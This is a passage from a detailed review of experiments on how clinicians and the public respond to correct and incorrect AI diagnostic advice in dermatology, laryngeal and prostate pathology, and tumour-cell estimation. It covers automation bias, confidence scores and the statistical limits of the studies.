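The written explanations were persuasive partly because of how the researchers produced them. Another network predicted the diagnosis. The researchers gave GPT-4V that prediction and the photograph, and told it to list only the visible reasons for the prediction. GPT-4V did this even when the prediction was wrong.

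In one case, the network classified an unusual-looking mole as a melanoma. The explanation listed features such as one half not matching the other, which is a warning sign of melanoma but can also occur in a harmless mole. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations more often presented an ambiguous feature as evidence for the predicted diagnosis than included an invented one, which was rare. Someone who had just learned the warning signs could check that the feature was there, but would not know how often it appears in harmless moles.

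Three dermatologists rated how accurate and informative each explanation was. When the AI was right, poorly rated written explanations raised the public's accuracy about 11 points more than poorly rated heatmaps. When the AI was wrong, highly rated written explanations lowered accuracy 12 points more than highly rated heatmaps (p = 0.033). So an explanation can describe the image well and still mislead people about the diagnosis.

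These results may not apply to every language model. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions may have made the explanations sound more confident, and they ran the public experiment in spring 2024, with a model that is now old. A system that also listed the evidence against its diagnosis might mislead fewer people, but the researchers did not test one.

### Did expertise protect the physicians?

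The physicians had a harder task than the public. They typed up to three diagnoses for each of 12 images, mostly of eczema, Lyme disease, cutaneous T-cell lymphoma and pityriasis rosea (a rash that usually clears up on its own). Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% of the time with it. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy changed by an estimated 2 percentage points or less, approximately, for every type of explanation.

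Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected the physicians. Xu told Zewe that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while other people use the explanation to form an opinion. That may be right, but the physicians' low starting accuracy makes this experiment a poor test of it.

The physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could fall by at most 11.5 points. If wrong advice had made them lose 30% of their right answers, roughly the public's rate with written explanations, their accuracy would have fallen by only 3.5 points. The experiment was too small to rule out a drop of that size. For example, when the AI was wrong, the 95% confidence interval for written explanations compared with the prediction alone ran from 9 points worse to 15 points better.

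The physicians also had few correct answers that wrong advice could change. Only about half of the physicians diagnosed the images before seeing the AI, and each saw wrong advice on two or three images. If they were right on 11.5% of those images, the whole group had only about 22 correct diagnoses to lose. Members of the public, who were right about 70% of the time, each had more than one such diagnosis.

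Most of the physicians' first answers were wrong, so wrong advice would mostly have moved them from one wrong diagnosis to another, as it sometimes did in Groh's experiment. Such changes don't affect measured accuracy.

The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, which allows a fairer comparison. They report that the students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether the AI was right or wrong. The share of "deferential" participants was about 7 percentage points lower among physicians (p = 0.037) and among participants who knew more about skin disease (p = 0.005).

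The researchers called participants deferential if they got no image right when the AI was wrong, which mixes deference with ignorance. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of getting each image right would get two out of two wrong 78% of the time, and so be counted as deferential. For a member of the public with a 70% chance, this would happen only 9% of the time. Students who know less about skin disease will therefore tend to look more deferential even if they pay no more attention to the AI.

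The same problem affects the study's finding that deferential people were less accurate before they saw any advice. Xu concludes that those who most need help are often the easiest to mislead. That may be true, but people with low unaided accuracy were bound to meet the definition of deferential more often.

The preprint shows a less regular relationship between clinical experience and resistance to wrong advice than the direct increase Columbia DBMI describes. The deferential share was 16 points lower among participants with 10 to 20 years of experience than among those with 1 to 3 years, but it was not clearly lower among those with 5 to 10 years or more than 20.

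Other experiments give stronger evidence that knowledge of skin disease helps. When given wrong advice, the general practitioners in Micocci's study lost about half of their correct answers, while the dermatologists in Küper's lost only about a seventh. General medical training may therefore protect doctors less than the *Nature Medicine* study suggests, at least when they would otherwise have made the correct diagnosis.

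The effect of different explanations on the physicians' accuracy is also uncertain. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with a prediction alone and by 17.7 points with the language model's explanation, the smallest gain of the four conditions. Zewe reports that clinicians did best without an explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Written explanations did seem to help physicians judge when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with these explanations, compared with 0.08 unaided (p = 0.018 for the difference). Better judgment of their own accuracy may help physicians decide when to order a test or ask a specialist, which could help patients even if the first diagnosis is no better.

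### Seeing the AI's answer first

In both experiments, half of the participants answered once before seeing the AI's suggestion and again after seeing it. The other half saw the suggestion from the start, gave an answer, and then reviewed that answer after the suggestion had disappeared. Because both groups answered twice, a second look at the image cannot by itself explain a difference between them.

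Xu and colleagues state in their abstract that when the AI was wrong, showing its answer first led to worse outcomes for both physicians and the public. They recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, to avoid anchoring on it. The figures in the preprint suggest the same effect but are not conclusive.

Among the public, the share of deferential participants was on average 8.4 percentage points higher when the AI came first, but the difference was not statistically significant for any of the four displays (p = 0.067 to 0.170). Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, for those who saw the language model's explanation. The 153 physicians were split among eight combinations of display and order, with about 19 in each, so 19 points is about four people.

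The definition of deference is less of a problem here. The researchers randomized the order, so the two groups should have been about equally knowledgeable on average, and a real difference between them would have to come from the order. But each group had so few physicians that a handful of unusually weak or strong ones could still have produced the result.

The order made no clear difference to final accuracy. The estimated difference was half a point among the public (p = 0.65) and 2 points among physicians (p = 0.57). The confidence interval for physicians ran from 9 points worse with the AI first to 5 points better, so a moderate effect is still possible.

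Deferring more to an AI that is usually right can leave overall accuracy unchanged, because people lose some correct answers but also accept more good advice. Berger and colleagues found that people who have already given an answer reject a lot of correct advice. A clinic that asks doctors to answer first may therefore prevent some helpful switches as well as some harmful ones.

### Explanations for dermatologists

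In 2024, Chanda and colleagues tested AI explanations with dermatologists, who were again telling melanomas from moles. The AI named the features that supported its diagnosis and marked them on the image, much as a dermatologist would. Dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the AI more when it gave these explanations than when it gave none. Xu and colleagues note that the explanations did not clearly improve accuracy.

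Among the dermatologists in Küper's study, higher trust was associated with accepting more wrong advice as well as more correct advice. An explanation that raises trust in every diagnosis equally would not help doctors choose which ones to reject.

A follow-up experiment did find that explanations improved accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 dermoscopic images while a device tracked their eye movements. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 2.8 percentage points higher with the explanations than with a standard AI. On 16 images, that is about one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists.

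The dermatologists' eyes paused on more points when they disagreed with the AI and when the lesion was complex, which the researchers interpret as a sign of greater mental effort. This suggests that the dermatologists did not simply accept a diagnosis that contradicted their own. But they might look just as hard at an image before rejecting correct advice as before rejecting incorrect advice, so the extra effort doesn't show that they made good decisions.

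The main results of both experiments pool cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so they don't show whether explanations prevent harmful switches. Average accuracy can rise even if harmful switches become more common. This seems to have happened with the public in Xu's experiment, where written explanations had the largest overall gain in accuracy but also the largest loss when the AI was wrong. To learn whether dermatologists respond differently, researchers would need to compare harmful switch rates with and without explanations for the same wrong AI diagnoses.

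The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* includes 33 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' trust, 24 of which found a positive effect, but only six that measured the effect on safety. Two of those six found that explanations improved safety, two found that they worsened it, one had mixed results and one found no effect.

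## Throat and prostate biopsies: cancers missed after wrong AI advice

An AI can also show a confidence score beside each prediction, so that clinicians know which ones to double-check. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, gave eight French pathologists such a model. They missed fewer throat cancers with it than without it. But in about five readings, a pathologist who had found a cancer unaided missed it after seeing a wrong prediction, even though the display marked that prediction as low confidence.

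### Four grades of throat tissue

The biopsies came from the larynx (the voice box) and the part of the throat beside it. Pathologists grade this tissue as normal, low-grade dysplasia, high-grade dysplasia or invasive carcinoma. Dysplasia means that cells in the lining look abnormal but have not grown into the tissue below, as they have in invasive carcinoma. Pathologists often disagree on the grade because there are no sharp boundaries between grades and no antibody stain helps to separate them.

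Each of the eight pathologists read 115 slides from 101 patients with and without the model, in a randomised crossover with at least two weeks between sessions. Three specialised in head and neck pathology, and two were newly board-certified. Two other experts set the reference diagnoses, first separately and then by discussing the slides they disagreed on. The model was trained on 1,949 slides from one Paris hospital, which also supplied the test slides.

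The table shows how often the model and the pathologists recognised each grade. The slide counts follow from the model's published scores.

| Reference diagnosis | Slides | Model alone | Pathologists unaided | Pathologists aided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 25 | 68% | 55% | 70% |
| Low-grade dysplasia | 22 | 55% | 45% | 44% |
| High-grade dysplasia | 29 | 41% | 61% | 61% |
| Invasive carcinoma | 39 | 85% | 83% | 89% |

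Across all four grades, accuracy works out to about 64% for the model, 64% for the unaided pathologists and 69% for the aided ones. The pathologists disagreed with the model in about a third of the aided readings. They recognised high-grade dysplasia as often as they had without it, although the model missed 17 of the 29 cases.

Pathologists' accuracy on high-grade dysplasia rose from 78.8% unaided to 80.3% with assistance, a difference that was not statistically significant. The abstract reports that assisted pathologists were more accurate, but it compares them with the model alone.

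The pathologists' average agreement with each other also rose, from 0.62 to 0.74 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But pathologists who follow the same model will agree more even when it is wrong. Syrnioti and colleagues warn that researchers need to find out how much of the greater agreement in AI studies comes from this effect.

### Cancers gained and cancers lost

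Eight pathologists read 39 cancers with and without the model, giving 312 cancer readings in each condition. With the model, sensitivity rose from 82.7% to 88.8%, so missed cancers fell from 54 to 35. Wrong diagnoses of invasive carcinoma also fell, from about 36 to about 32, so the pathologists did not catch more cancers simply by diagnosing cancer more readily.

The model missed six of the cancers, so the pathologists saw wrong advice in 48 cancer readings. They missed the cancer in 19 of these (40%), compared with 16 of 264 readings (6%) when the model correctly predicted cancer. Their 60% accuracy after wrong advice is close to the 57% in the liver study by Kiani and colleagues.

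In five of the 19 readings, spread over four slides, the same pathologist had found the cancer without AI. The paper reports this count only briefly, but its notes on the individual slides are consistent with it. In the other 14 readings, the pathologist missed the cancer both with and without AI, so the wrong advice did not replace a correct diagnosis.

The pathologists therefore missed 19 fewer cancers overall, despite missing five more after wrong advice. If nothing else changed on the six slides the model got wrong, correct advice must have helped them find a net 24 more cancers on the other slides.

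The pathologists missed only five cancers with the model that they found without it, but wrong advice also had few chances to do harm. They found the cancer with the model in 29 of the 48 readings, so adding the five they lost, they could have been right unaided in at most 34. They therefore lost at least 15% of the correct diagnoses that the model contradicted. As in any crossover study, some of these reversals may have had nothing to do with the model.

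The pathologists may have missed more cancers by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. In the 16 misses where the model correctly predicted carcinoma, 12 of them with high confidence, the pathologists chose high-grade dysplasia. The dermatologists in Maron's study also lost more correct diagnoses by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. Still, calling a cancer high-grade dysplasia is a less serious mistake than calling it normal.

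The evidence that the model improved sensitivity is weaker than the published p-value of 0.029 suggests. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect only an improvement. A two-sided test, which also allows for harm, would give about 0.058, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. They also compared aided and unaided readings on five measures for each of the four grades, and with 20 comparisons, at least one p-value could easily fall below 0.05 by chance.

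### Six difficult slides

Four of the six cancers that the model missed were on slides cut at a shallow angle to the surface of the tissue. Such a cut blurs the layers of the lining and makes it hard to see whether abnormal cells have broken through. Crushing had damaged the tissue on another slide. On the last, the cancer lay under a normal-looking surface, which is unusual.

These features can mislead people as well as models. On two of the slides cut at an angle, the pathologists who missed the cancer with the model had also missed it unaided. They had to choose a grade from that slide alone, whereas in a hospital they could have asked for deeper slices of the same biopsy or for a new biopsy.

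The researchers report that the specialists' mistakes were less serious than those of less experienced readers. One specialist accepted the model's prediction of high-grade dysplasia, and another rejected its prediction of low-grade dysplasia but chose high-grade dysplasia instead of cancer. A newly certified pathologist and a non-specialist accepted predictions of low-grade dysplasia or normal tissue. A patient diagnosed with high-grade dysplasia would probably get closer follow-up, so doctors would have a better chance of finding the cancer later.

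These examples are weak evidence that expertise protects against wrong advice. The first specialist accepted the model's answer, as the less experienced readers did, and made a milder mistake only because the model's was milder. The second specialist showed independent judgment but still missed the cancer. The study, with three specialists and 19 misses in total, is too small to show how much less often specialists accept wrong advice.

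### Why the confidence warning failed

Lubrano, Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Efficient Confidence Score for Grading Whole Slide Images*, describe how the score works. The network first estimates a risk $r_i$ for each of the four grades, which is the expected cost of choosing that grade. During training, medically serious errors cost more than minor ones. A formula then turns the risks into probabilities, so that the grade with the lowest risk gets the highest probability:

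$$p_i = \frac{e^{-r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{-r_j}}$$

The confidence score is the gap between the two highest probabilities:

$$\text{confidence} = p_{\text{highest}} - p_{\text{second highest}}$$

The score is 5% if the model gives 45% to low-grade dysplasia and 40% to high-grade dysplasia, and 84% if it gives 90% to one grade and 6% to the next most likely. In the reader study, the pathologists saw the predicted grade, the score as a percentage and a label of "high" or "low" confidence. They could also turn on a heatmap.

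The confidence score was good at identifying unreliable predictions. Lubrano and colleagues tested it on 128 slides from the same hospital, which they divided into a more confident half and a less confident half. When the model classified a slide as normal, it was wrong about 50% of the time in the less confident half and 13% of the time in the more confident half. It missed no cancers in the more confident half. This matches the reader study, where all six missed cancers had low confidence scores.

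Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues conclude that the less experienced pathologists did not take the score into account. All readers had received a written guide and a video call tutorial, which the researchers now consider insufficient. They suggest a pop-up alert for low-confidence predictions but did not test one.

The display may also have contributed to the problem, because it did not show which grade the model ranked second. A pathologist who saw "low-grade dysplasia" with low confidence might have assumed that the other likely answer was normal tissue and seen no reason to look again for cancer. Showing the probability of cancer separately might have been a more useful warning, at least if the model gave cancer a substantial probability on these slides.

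The warning may still have prevented some mistakes. With the model's help, the pathologists' kappa rose from 0.73 to 0.81 on high-confidence predictions but hardly changed on low-confidence ones, going from 0.52 to 0.53. Perhaps most pathologists ignored the low-confidence advice, or it helped about as often as it harmed. No group saw the predictions without the confidence scores, so the study cannot show whether the scores reduced harmful switches.

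Another option is to hide low-confidence predictions. Lubrano and colleagues suggest filtering out such slides or asking for a second opinion on them. In the reader study, hiding these predictions would have removed the wrong advice on all six missed cancers. The pathologists would also have lost little useful advice, because the low-confidence predictions did not improve their average agreement. But hiding them could have prevented only about five of the misses, since the pathologists had also made the other 14 without AI. A second opinion might have caught some of those.

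A high score doesn't guarantee a correct prediction either. The paper reports that the model classified three high-grade dysplasias as cancer, two of them with high confidence, and that the pathologists corrected all three. The model's published specificity implies six such false alarms, so the paper may not describe them all.

### Prostate cancer, 2020: five correct readings lost after wrong advice

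Earlier experiments on prostate biopsies found large gains and few errors caused by AI. To diagnose prostate cancer, a doctor takes thin cores of tissue with a needle, and a pathologist searches them for cancer that may be less than a millimetre across. Extra stains can help confirm a suspicious spot, but only after someone has noticed it. An AI that points out possible cancers could therefore be especially useful.

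Raciti, Sue and colleagues (2020), in *Novel Artificial Intelligence System Increases the Detection of Prostate Cancer*, tested Paige Prostate Alpha, a system from the US company Paige. When it detected cancer, it placed a crosshair on the most suspicious area. Three general pathologists read 232 slides unaided, then read them again with the AI about four weeks later. Their average sensitivity rose from 74% to 90%. Specificity fell from 97% to 95%, but this drop could be due to chance. For tumours under 0.6 millimetres, sensitivity rose from 46% to 83%.

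The paper reports that 22 of 609 correct unaided readings became wrong in the aided session, and that 61 of 87 wrong readings became right. The table divides the readings by whether the AI was right about the slide.

| Change from unaided to aided reading | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 59 | 2 |
| Right to wrong | 17 | 5 |
| Wrong both times | 19 | 7 |
| Right both times | 580 | 7 |

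The last row corrects what seems to be an error in the paper, which states that the AI was right in all 587 readings that stayed correct. The AI misclassified seven slides, and three pathologists read each one, so 21 readings involved wrong advice. The other rows account for only 14 of these, so in the remaining seven the pathologist must have stayed right despite the AI.

Raciti and colleagues conclude that the AI was unlikely to have caused the incorrect diagnoses. This conclusion is reasonable for the 17 readings in which the AI was right. They suggest that seeing the AI flag small tumours may have made the pathologists too quick to see cancer on other slides, or that pathologists vary in how they judge small lesions.

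The other five readings are harder to dismiss. The pathologists had been right in 12 readings where the AI was wrong, and they changed to the wrong answer in five (42%). When the AI was right, they abandoned only 17 of 597 correct answers (3%). Some of this difference may be because the AI failed on harder slides. On one of these slides, the tumour measured 0.2 millimetres and lay out of focus in a fold of tissue, and all three pathologists missed it both times. Still, the 42% is close to the 39% harmful switch rate among Maron's dermatologists, although it comes from only 12 readings.

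Wrong advice did little damage overall because the AI was wrong on only 3% of the slides. Its high accuracy also gave the pathologists little practice at spotting its mistakes.

The gain in sensitivity may be larger than pathologists would see in routine work. All three read the slides without AI first, and none of them routinely used digital slides, so practice may explain part of the gain. They also had no extra stains and could not consult a colleague. Raciti and colleagues cite published estimates that pathologists miss 1–3% of prostate cancers, with some as high as 10%, whereas the unaided readers missed 26%. Paige funded the study, and most of its authors worked for the company or owned shares in it.

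In another 2020 experiment, reported in *Evaluation of the Use of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Pathologist Assessment*, Steiner, Nagpal and colleagues had pathologists grade prostate cancer biopsies with and without an AI tool. The Gleason grade describes how abnormal the cancer looks and helps doctors decide whether a patient needs surgery or radiotherapy, or can safely have regular monitoring. A wrong grade can lead to the wrong treatment even if the pathologist has found the cancer. Syrnioti and colleagues cite the study among those in which pathologists using AI did better than pathologists or AI alone. That average improvement doesn't show how many correct grades the pathologists abandoned after wrong advice.

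### An AI that was always right

Meyer, Khademi and colleagues (2022) tested pathologists with a mock AI that always recommended the correct Gleason grade, as CAP Today's *Use of artificial intelligence in clinical diagnosis* (2022) explains. Their paper, *Impact of artificial intelligence on pathologists' decisions*, concludes that pathologists are willing to rely on AI "regardless of accuracy or explanations", but the experiment did not test whether they would accept wrong advice.

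The 116 participants, who included students, graded 12 prostate biopsies. They had no AI advice for four, advice alone for another four, and advice with information about the algorithm's accuracy and methods for the rest. They were right 92% of the time with advice and 87% without it. The extra information made no significant difference. Participants who thought AI was useful in general relied on the advice more, but their opinion of this particular tool did not predict how much they relied on it.

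The experiment therefore suggests that telling pathologists how accurate an AI is may not change how much they rely on it. The researchers did not include an inaccurate AI, so they could not test whether pathologists would rely on one just as much. Participants might have noticed its errors and become more cautious, as the doctors in Groh's skin experiment seem to have done with the weaker classifier. Meyer and colleagues also recruited through an open Facebook group and did not check credentials, so some participants may not have been pathologists.

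### Prostate studies since then

The US Food and Drug Administration has since approved Paige Prostate, as Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2024) note in *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management*. In a larger test of the system, *Clinical validation of artificial intelligence augmented pathology diagnosis demonstrates significant gains* (Raciti, Sue and colleagues, 2023), 18 pathologists read 610 slides from 218 institutions, viewing each slide unaided and then immediately again with the AI. Syrnioti and colleagues report that the AI's mistakes led pathologists to change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one in a small number of cases, so the harm seen in the 2020 experiment was not unique to its three readers.

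In *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Cancer Diagnosis Improves the Efficiency of Pathologists in Prostatic Biopsies* (Eloy, Marques and colleagues, 2023), four pathologists read 105 biopsies. Their accuracy without AI was already 95%, and the main benefits of the AI were faster reports, fewer requests for second opinions and fewer extra stains. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026), a prospective study at several British hospitals, also found that AI could reduce unnecessary tests, as well as improve accuracy. But extra stains and second opinions can also catch an AI's mistakes, so a laboratory that uses fewer of them depends more on the AI being right.

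*Influence of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Gleason Grading and Prostate Cancer Detection*, a Dutch study, covered 130 consecutive cases at two hospitals between January and June 2025. One of three prostate specialists read each biopsy without AI and then with it. The unaided reading served as the reference standard, so it is possible to count how often the AI changed a specialist's mind, but each change could be either a new mistake or the correction of an earlier one.

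## Estimating the share of tumour cells: wrong AI figures and time pressure

A pathologist estimating a percentage can move partway towards a wrong AI figure rather than fully accept or reject it. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 small tissue images. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reported how often experts gave up a correct estimate because of a wrong AI figure. A fuller analysis in March 2026 added how far the AI's figures shifted the estimates. The experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average with the AI. But when the estimates were used to decide whether a sample had enough tumour cells for a genetic test, harmful changes of answer slightly outnumbered helpful ones.

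### Why the percentage matters for genetic tests

Doctors use genetic tests of tumours to choose drug treatments. A tumour sample also contains normal cells, whose DNA dilutes the tumour's. If tumour cells make up 25% of a sample and each has a mutation in one of its two copies of a gene, only about 12.5% of the gene copies in the sample carry the mutation. Every test can miss a mutation when the share of copies carrying it is below a certain limit.

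A pathologist who overestimates the share of tumour cells may therefore approve a sample that cannot give a reliable result. If the test finds no mutation, the patient may miss out on a suitable drug. *Neoplastic cell percentage estimation in tissue samples for molecular oncology* (Dufraing, van Krieken and colleagues, 2019) sets out recommendations agreed by ten European pathologists, including adding a warning to the report when a test finds no mutation in a sample whose share is below the test's limit. A pathologist who has overestimated the share would see no need for the warning. Underestimating usually does less harm, but it can lead to an unnecessary repeat biopsy, according to *Estimating Tumor Proportion in Smear Slides for Reliable Molecular Analysis*.

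Pathologists are not very good at estimating the share of tumour cells. They have to judge the share of cells rather than the area the cells cover, and large tumour cells stand out more than small inflammatory cells, which contain about the same amount of DNA. Counting cells one by one would take too long. Dufraing and colleagues cite studies in which estimates varied between pathologists by as much as 20% on average. In *The estimation of tumor cell percentage for molecular testing by pathologists* (2014), pathologists judged in 27 of 72 observations that a sample with too few tumour cells had enough.

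### Twenty images and a ten-second countdown

The group consisted of 25 pathologists, two trainees and one laboratory professional who was not a physician. Fifteen of the 28 had more than 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the share of tumour cells in every image unaided, then again two weeks later with the AI's figure on the screen.

The AI was a working model that located the cells in an image, classified each as a tumour cell or not, and calculated the percentage. The researchers had trained it on one collection of breast cancer images, but took most of the 20 test images from two other collections, one of which contained bowel cancer images. The model was highly accurate on about half of the test images and made substantial errors on the rest. Besides the percentage, readers saw an example of each type of cell and could turn on coloured dots that marked every cell the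 model had found. Readers who suspected an error could check, for instance, whether the model had mistaken inflammatory cells for tumour cells.

Readers had a ten-second countdown for half of the images in each session. The image blurred after three quarters of that time, but readers could still enter an estimate after the countdown ended. The researchers chose ten seconds because the fastest person in a pilot test needed about that long per image.

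The researchers used a cutoff of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the reference value, which came from images in which researchers had labelled individual cells. If the true share is 30%, an estimate of 90% is correct and one of 24% is wrong. The cutoff depends on the test, and panels that examine many genes at once generally need at least 20%, according to *Calculating the Tumor Nuclei Content for Comprehensive Cancer Panel Testing* (2020). With that cutoff, some of the estimates between 20% and 25% would be marked differently.

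### Smaller errors, but more harmful switches than helpful ones

The table shows how far the estimates were from the reference value on average, in percentage points.

| | Unaided | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| Ten-second countdown | 15.3 | 12.2 |

The overall improvement with AI was statistically significant (p < 0.01). Everyone used the AI in the second session, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

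The experts made 560 estimates with the AI. In 38 of these, they had been on the correct side of 25% unaided but followed the AI to the wrong side. In 29, they followed it from the wrong side to the correct one. That is a net loss of nine correct answers, or 1.6% of all aided estimates. A split of 38 to 29 could easily occur by chance, so it doesn't show that the AI made the experts worse at approving samples. But there is also no sign that it made them better, despite the smaller average error.

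Both results can be true because most changes in an estimate do not move it across the 25% cutoff. If the true share is 70% and a reader moves from 40% to 60%, the error shrinks by 20 points, but both estimates are above the cutoff. If the true share is 22% and a reader moves from 21% to 27%, the error grows by only 4 points, but the reader now approves a sample with too few tumour cells. Dufraing and colleagues advise pathologists to take extra care with estimates near the cutoff and to discuss them with the laboratory that runs the test. An AI whose typical error is small could still do harm if it is unreliable near the cutoff.

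Rosbach and colleagues don't say how many of the 38 harmful switches went upwards, towards approving a poor sample, and how many went downwards, towards rejecting a good one. Upward switches are usually more serious.

### What the 7% rate measures

The 38 harmful switches are about 7% of the 560 aided estimates, but that total includes estimates where no harmful switch was possible. The 7% is therefore not comparable with the 39% among Maron's dermatologists, which is a share of only the cases where the reader was right at first and the AI was wrong. As a share of all aided readings, the dermatologists' harmful switches come to about 4%.

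The rate for the pathology experts on Maron's definition could be several times higher than 7%. Suppose the AI was on the wrong side of 25% for 5 of the 20 images, so the 28 experts saw wrong advice 140 times. If they were right unaided in 100 of those cases, the 38 harmful switches would give a rate of 38%. If the AI was instead wrong on 8 images and the experts were right unaided in 170 of 224 cases, the rate would be 22%. The researchers have published the anonymised estimates, so others could calculate the actual figure.

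*Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap* (Casu, 2026) describes the 7% as the share of initially correct judgments that pathologists abandoned. That share must be higher, because not all 560 of the experts' initial estimates were correct. The article also presents the figure as real patients who received wrong answers, but the experiment used research images and did not affect anyone's treatment.

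Rosbach and colleagues note that 7% falls within the 6% to 11% range that an earlier review found in other areas of medicine, and suggest that automation bias is fairly stable across settings. But the share of all aided answers that readers change because of wrong advice depends heavily on how often the advice is wrong. Two equally cautious groups of readers would have very different rates if one group's model made twice as many errors as the other's, so the match with earlier studies may be a coincidence.

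The number of harmful switches also depends on the choice of images. All 28 experts saw the same AI figure for a given image, so one misleading figure could produce up to 28 harmful switches, and the 38 in this experiment could have come from as few as two images.

Some of the 38 switches may also be ordinary variation between sessions, which the experiment could not measure because it had no second unaided session. The published data could be used to check this partially, by counting how often readers moved from the correct side of the cutoff to the wrong side when the AI was on the correct side. This count would probably underestimate the ordinary variation, because correct advice discourages readers from crossing the cutoff.

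### How far readers moved towards the AI

A count of switches misses every change that stays on one side of 25%. Psychologists who study advice measure partial changes with the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

Suppose a reader first estimates 20%, sees an AI figure of 45% and then answers 30%. The reader has moved 10 of the 25 points towards the AI figure, so the weight of advice is 10/25, or 0.4. A reader who stays at 20% has a weight of 0, and one who adopts 45% has a weight of 1. If the true share is 22%, a weight of 0.4 is enough to turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

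The measure is awkward for a reader who moves away from the advice. An answer of 15% in the same example gives −0.2. Rosbach and colleagues avoided negative values with a version that ignores the direction of each change:

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{|\text{final} - \text{initial}|}{|\text{final} - \text{advice}| + |\text{final} - \text{initial}|}$$

This again gives 0.4 for the reader who answered 30%. For the one who answered 15%, it gives 5/35, or 0.14, so moving away from the AI counts as slight reliance on it. The mean over all the estimates was 0.51, which is probably too high because any random change between the two sessions adds to it.

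The researchers also used a regression, which finds the weights that best predict the aided estimate from the reader's unaided estimate and the AI's figure. It allowed for some readers giving generally higher estimates than others. The result was approximately

$$\text{aided estimate} \approx \text{constant} + 0.55 \times \text{own estimate} + 0.44 \times \text{AI figure}$$

Readers therefore gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own. Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, and point out that people in other research moved only about 30% of the way towards advice on average. Giving advice substantial weight can improve an estimate. If two estimates are about equally good and their errors are unrelated, their average is usually closer to the truth than either one. But giving the same weight to a badly wrong figure does harm.

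To see whether readers did this, the researchers grouped the cases by whether the AI or the unaided reader was closer to the reference value.

| | Estimates | Weight on own estimate | Weight on AI figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI closer to the truth | 297 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Reader closer to the truth | 234 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Readers gave poor advice less weight but did not ignore it. With the second set of weights, a reader who had estimated 20% and saw an AI figure of 45% would answer between 28% and 29% on average, and so cross the cutoff.

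These weights probably overstate the AI's influence, because the regression cannot separate the effect of the advice from the effect of looking at the image again. If the AI is reasonably accurate and its figure is much higher than a reader's first estimate, the reader has probably guessed too low. Two weeks later, the same reader may give a higher estimate even without seeing the AI's figure, and the regression would count the change as a response to advice. The same problem affects the comparison of good and poor advice, because a second estimate close to the truth will also be close to the AI's figure whenever that figure is accurate.

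The dermatologists in Küper's study revised their ratings immediately after seeing the AI's ratings, and moved only about a tenth of the way towards them. They may have been more sceptical, or more attached to an answer they had just given. But some of the difference could come from the two-week gap in the pathology experiment. A comparison group that made both sets of estimates without AI would show how much.

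### Readers against the clock

| | No time limit | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on own estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on AI figure | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Mean reliance | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Harmful switches | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Mean error after a harmful switch | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

The rise in mean reliance was statistically significant (p = 0.017). Rosbach and colleagues conclude that hurried readers rely more on the AI to save effort, which is plausible because ten seconds leaves little time to inspect the coloured dots. However, hurried estimates also tend to be more erratic. If a reader's two estimates of an image differ more because both were rushed, the reliance measure rises even if the AI has no more influence than before. A rushed first estimate also predicts the second less well, which would shift weight in the regression from the reader's first estimate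 to the AI's.

Time pressure did not make harmful switches more frequent. The researchers suggest it made them more severe, because the estimates involved were about 8 points further from the truth. They didn't test that difference, which is based on 19 estimates in each condition. The errors had standard deviations of 17 and 21 points, so the difference could well be due to chance.

The AI may have been more useful under time pressure. It reduced the average error by about 3 points with the countdown and by 2 without it, though this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.46). Relying more on the AI when hurried increases both the benefit of its correct figures and the harm from its wrong ones.

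A countdown also imperfectly reproduces the time pressure of a busy laboratory. Pathologists usually feel pressure from the number of cases waiting, and can spend longer on a difficult one. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that readers may have taken less care in the study than with a patient's sample.

### Experience and confidence

The researchers used another regression to relate reliance to experience and confidence. They divided experience into four bands, from under 5 years to over 15, and readers rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5.

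| | Change in reliance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each step up in experience | −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.02 |
| Each extra point of confidence in the unaided estimate | −0.03 | −0.07 to 0.00 |
| Each extra point of confidence in the aided estimate | +0.08 | 0.04 to 0.12 |

A reader with more than 15 years of experience would score about 0.18 lower on reliance than an equally confident reader with less than 5. Only two of the 28 readers were in the lowest experience band, so the evidence about beginners is limited. Lower reliance also applies to good advice, and the researchers warn that experienced readers may make too little use of an accurate model. They don't report whether those readers made fewer harmful switches.

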